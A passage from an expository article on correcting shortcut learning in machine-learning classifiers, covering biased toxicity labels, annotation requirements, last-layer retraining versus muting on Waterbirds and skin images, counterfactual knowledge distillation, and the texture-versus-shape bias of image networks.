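Low accuracy on conflicting examples is not always a fault when the feature really affects the label. In a third dataset, Bansal and Sharma made half of the labels follow an added word and the other half follow the comment's original label. When the two disagree, even a model that uses both perfectly would be right only about half the time. Training a model to do well on the examples where the word is wrong would make it do worse on those where the word is right.

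An estimated effect can also reflect prejudice in the labels. In the same collection of comments, adding the word "gay" raised the estimated probability of a "toxic" label by 22 points, compared with 0.1 for "guys". A model that matched that effect would reproduce the raters' bias, a problem that also arose with Khani and Liang's comments. Engineers can set the target to zero for such words, but they can't determine from the data alone when to do so.

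### Missing labels, missing examples and missing features

All these methods need some annotation of the shortcut. Delzer and Bender note that annotating images by hand is often infeasible, and they found that an automatic tool, which clusters images by the regions that most influenced the model, struggled with complex features and very small groups. Muting needs the least annotation. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy to 81.8% with only 50 annotated images of one kind of bird, half on each background.

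Retraining also needs enough conflicting examples, since the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. A balanced set drawn from the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would contain only 224. Delzer and Bender's tissue images have eight training pictures in each conflicting group, so a balanced set would contain 32. Ahsan and colleagues measured the effect of such small sets on skin photographs, where coloured bandages were the shortcut for harmless growths. Without correction, ResNet50 scored 33.5% on its worst group.

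| Annotated images per group | Last-layer retraining | Muting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| 50 | 30.3% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 58.4% | 74.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 74.8% |

With 50 or fewer images per group, retraining lowered the worst group's accuracy. When conflicting examples are scarce, the validation set may not reveal such a drop, as with the tissue images. Scarcity can also affect estimates of the feature's effect. In one test, where the feature went against the rest of the text in only 1% of cases, the corrected estimate was almost as far off as the uncorrected one.

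Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds new examples to the training set. A program alters each training image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher familiar with the task checks the result. If only the background has changed, the altered image is added with its original label. This works even if the data contain no conflicting examples, and Delzer and Bender found it the most consistently effective of the five methods they compared. However, their teacher was a model that already had the right answers. In practice, an expert would have to check the images.

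A new last layer cannot use a core feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues joined handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, as Shah and colleagues had done. A new last layer identified the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in every image.

Smaller gaps in the features also limit what retraining the last layer can do. Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture, and an ordinary one classified only 21% of pictures by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the retrained last layer and to 60.3% with the fully retrained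 network.
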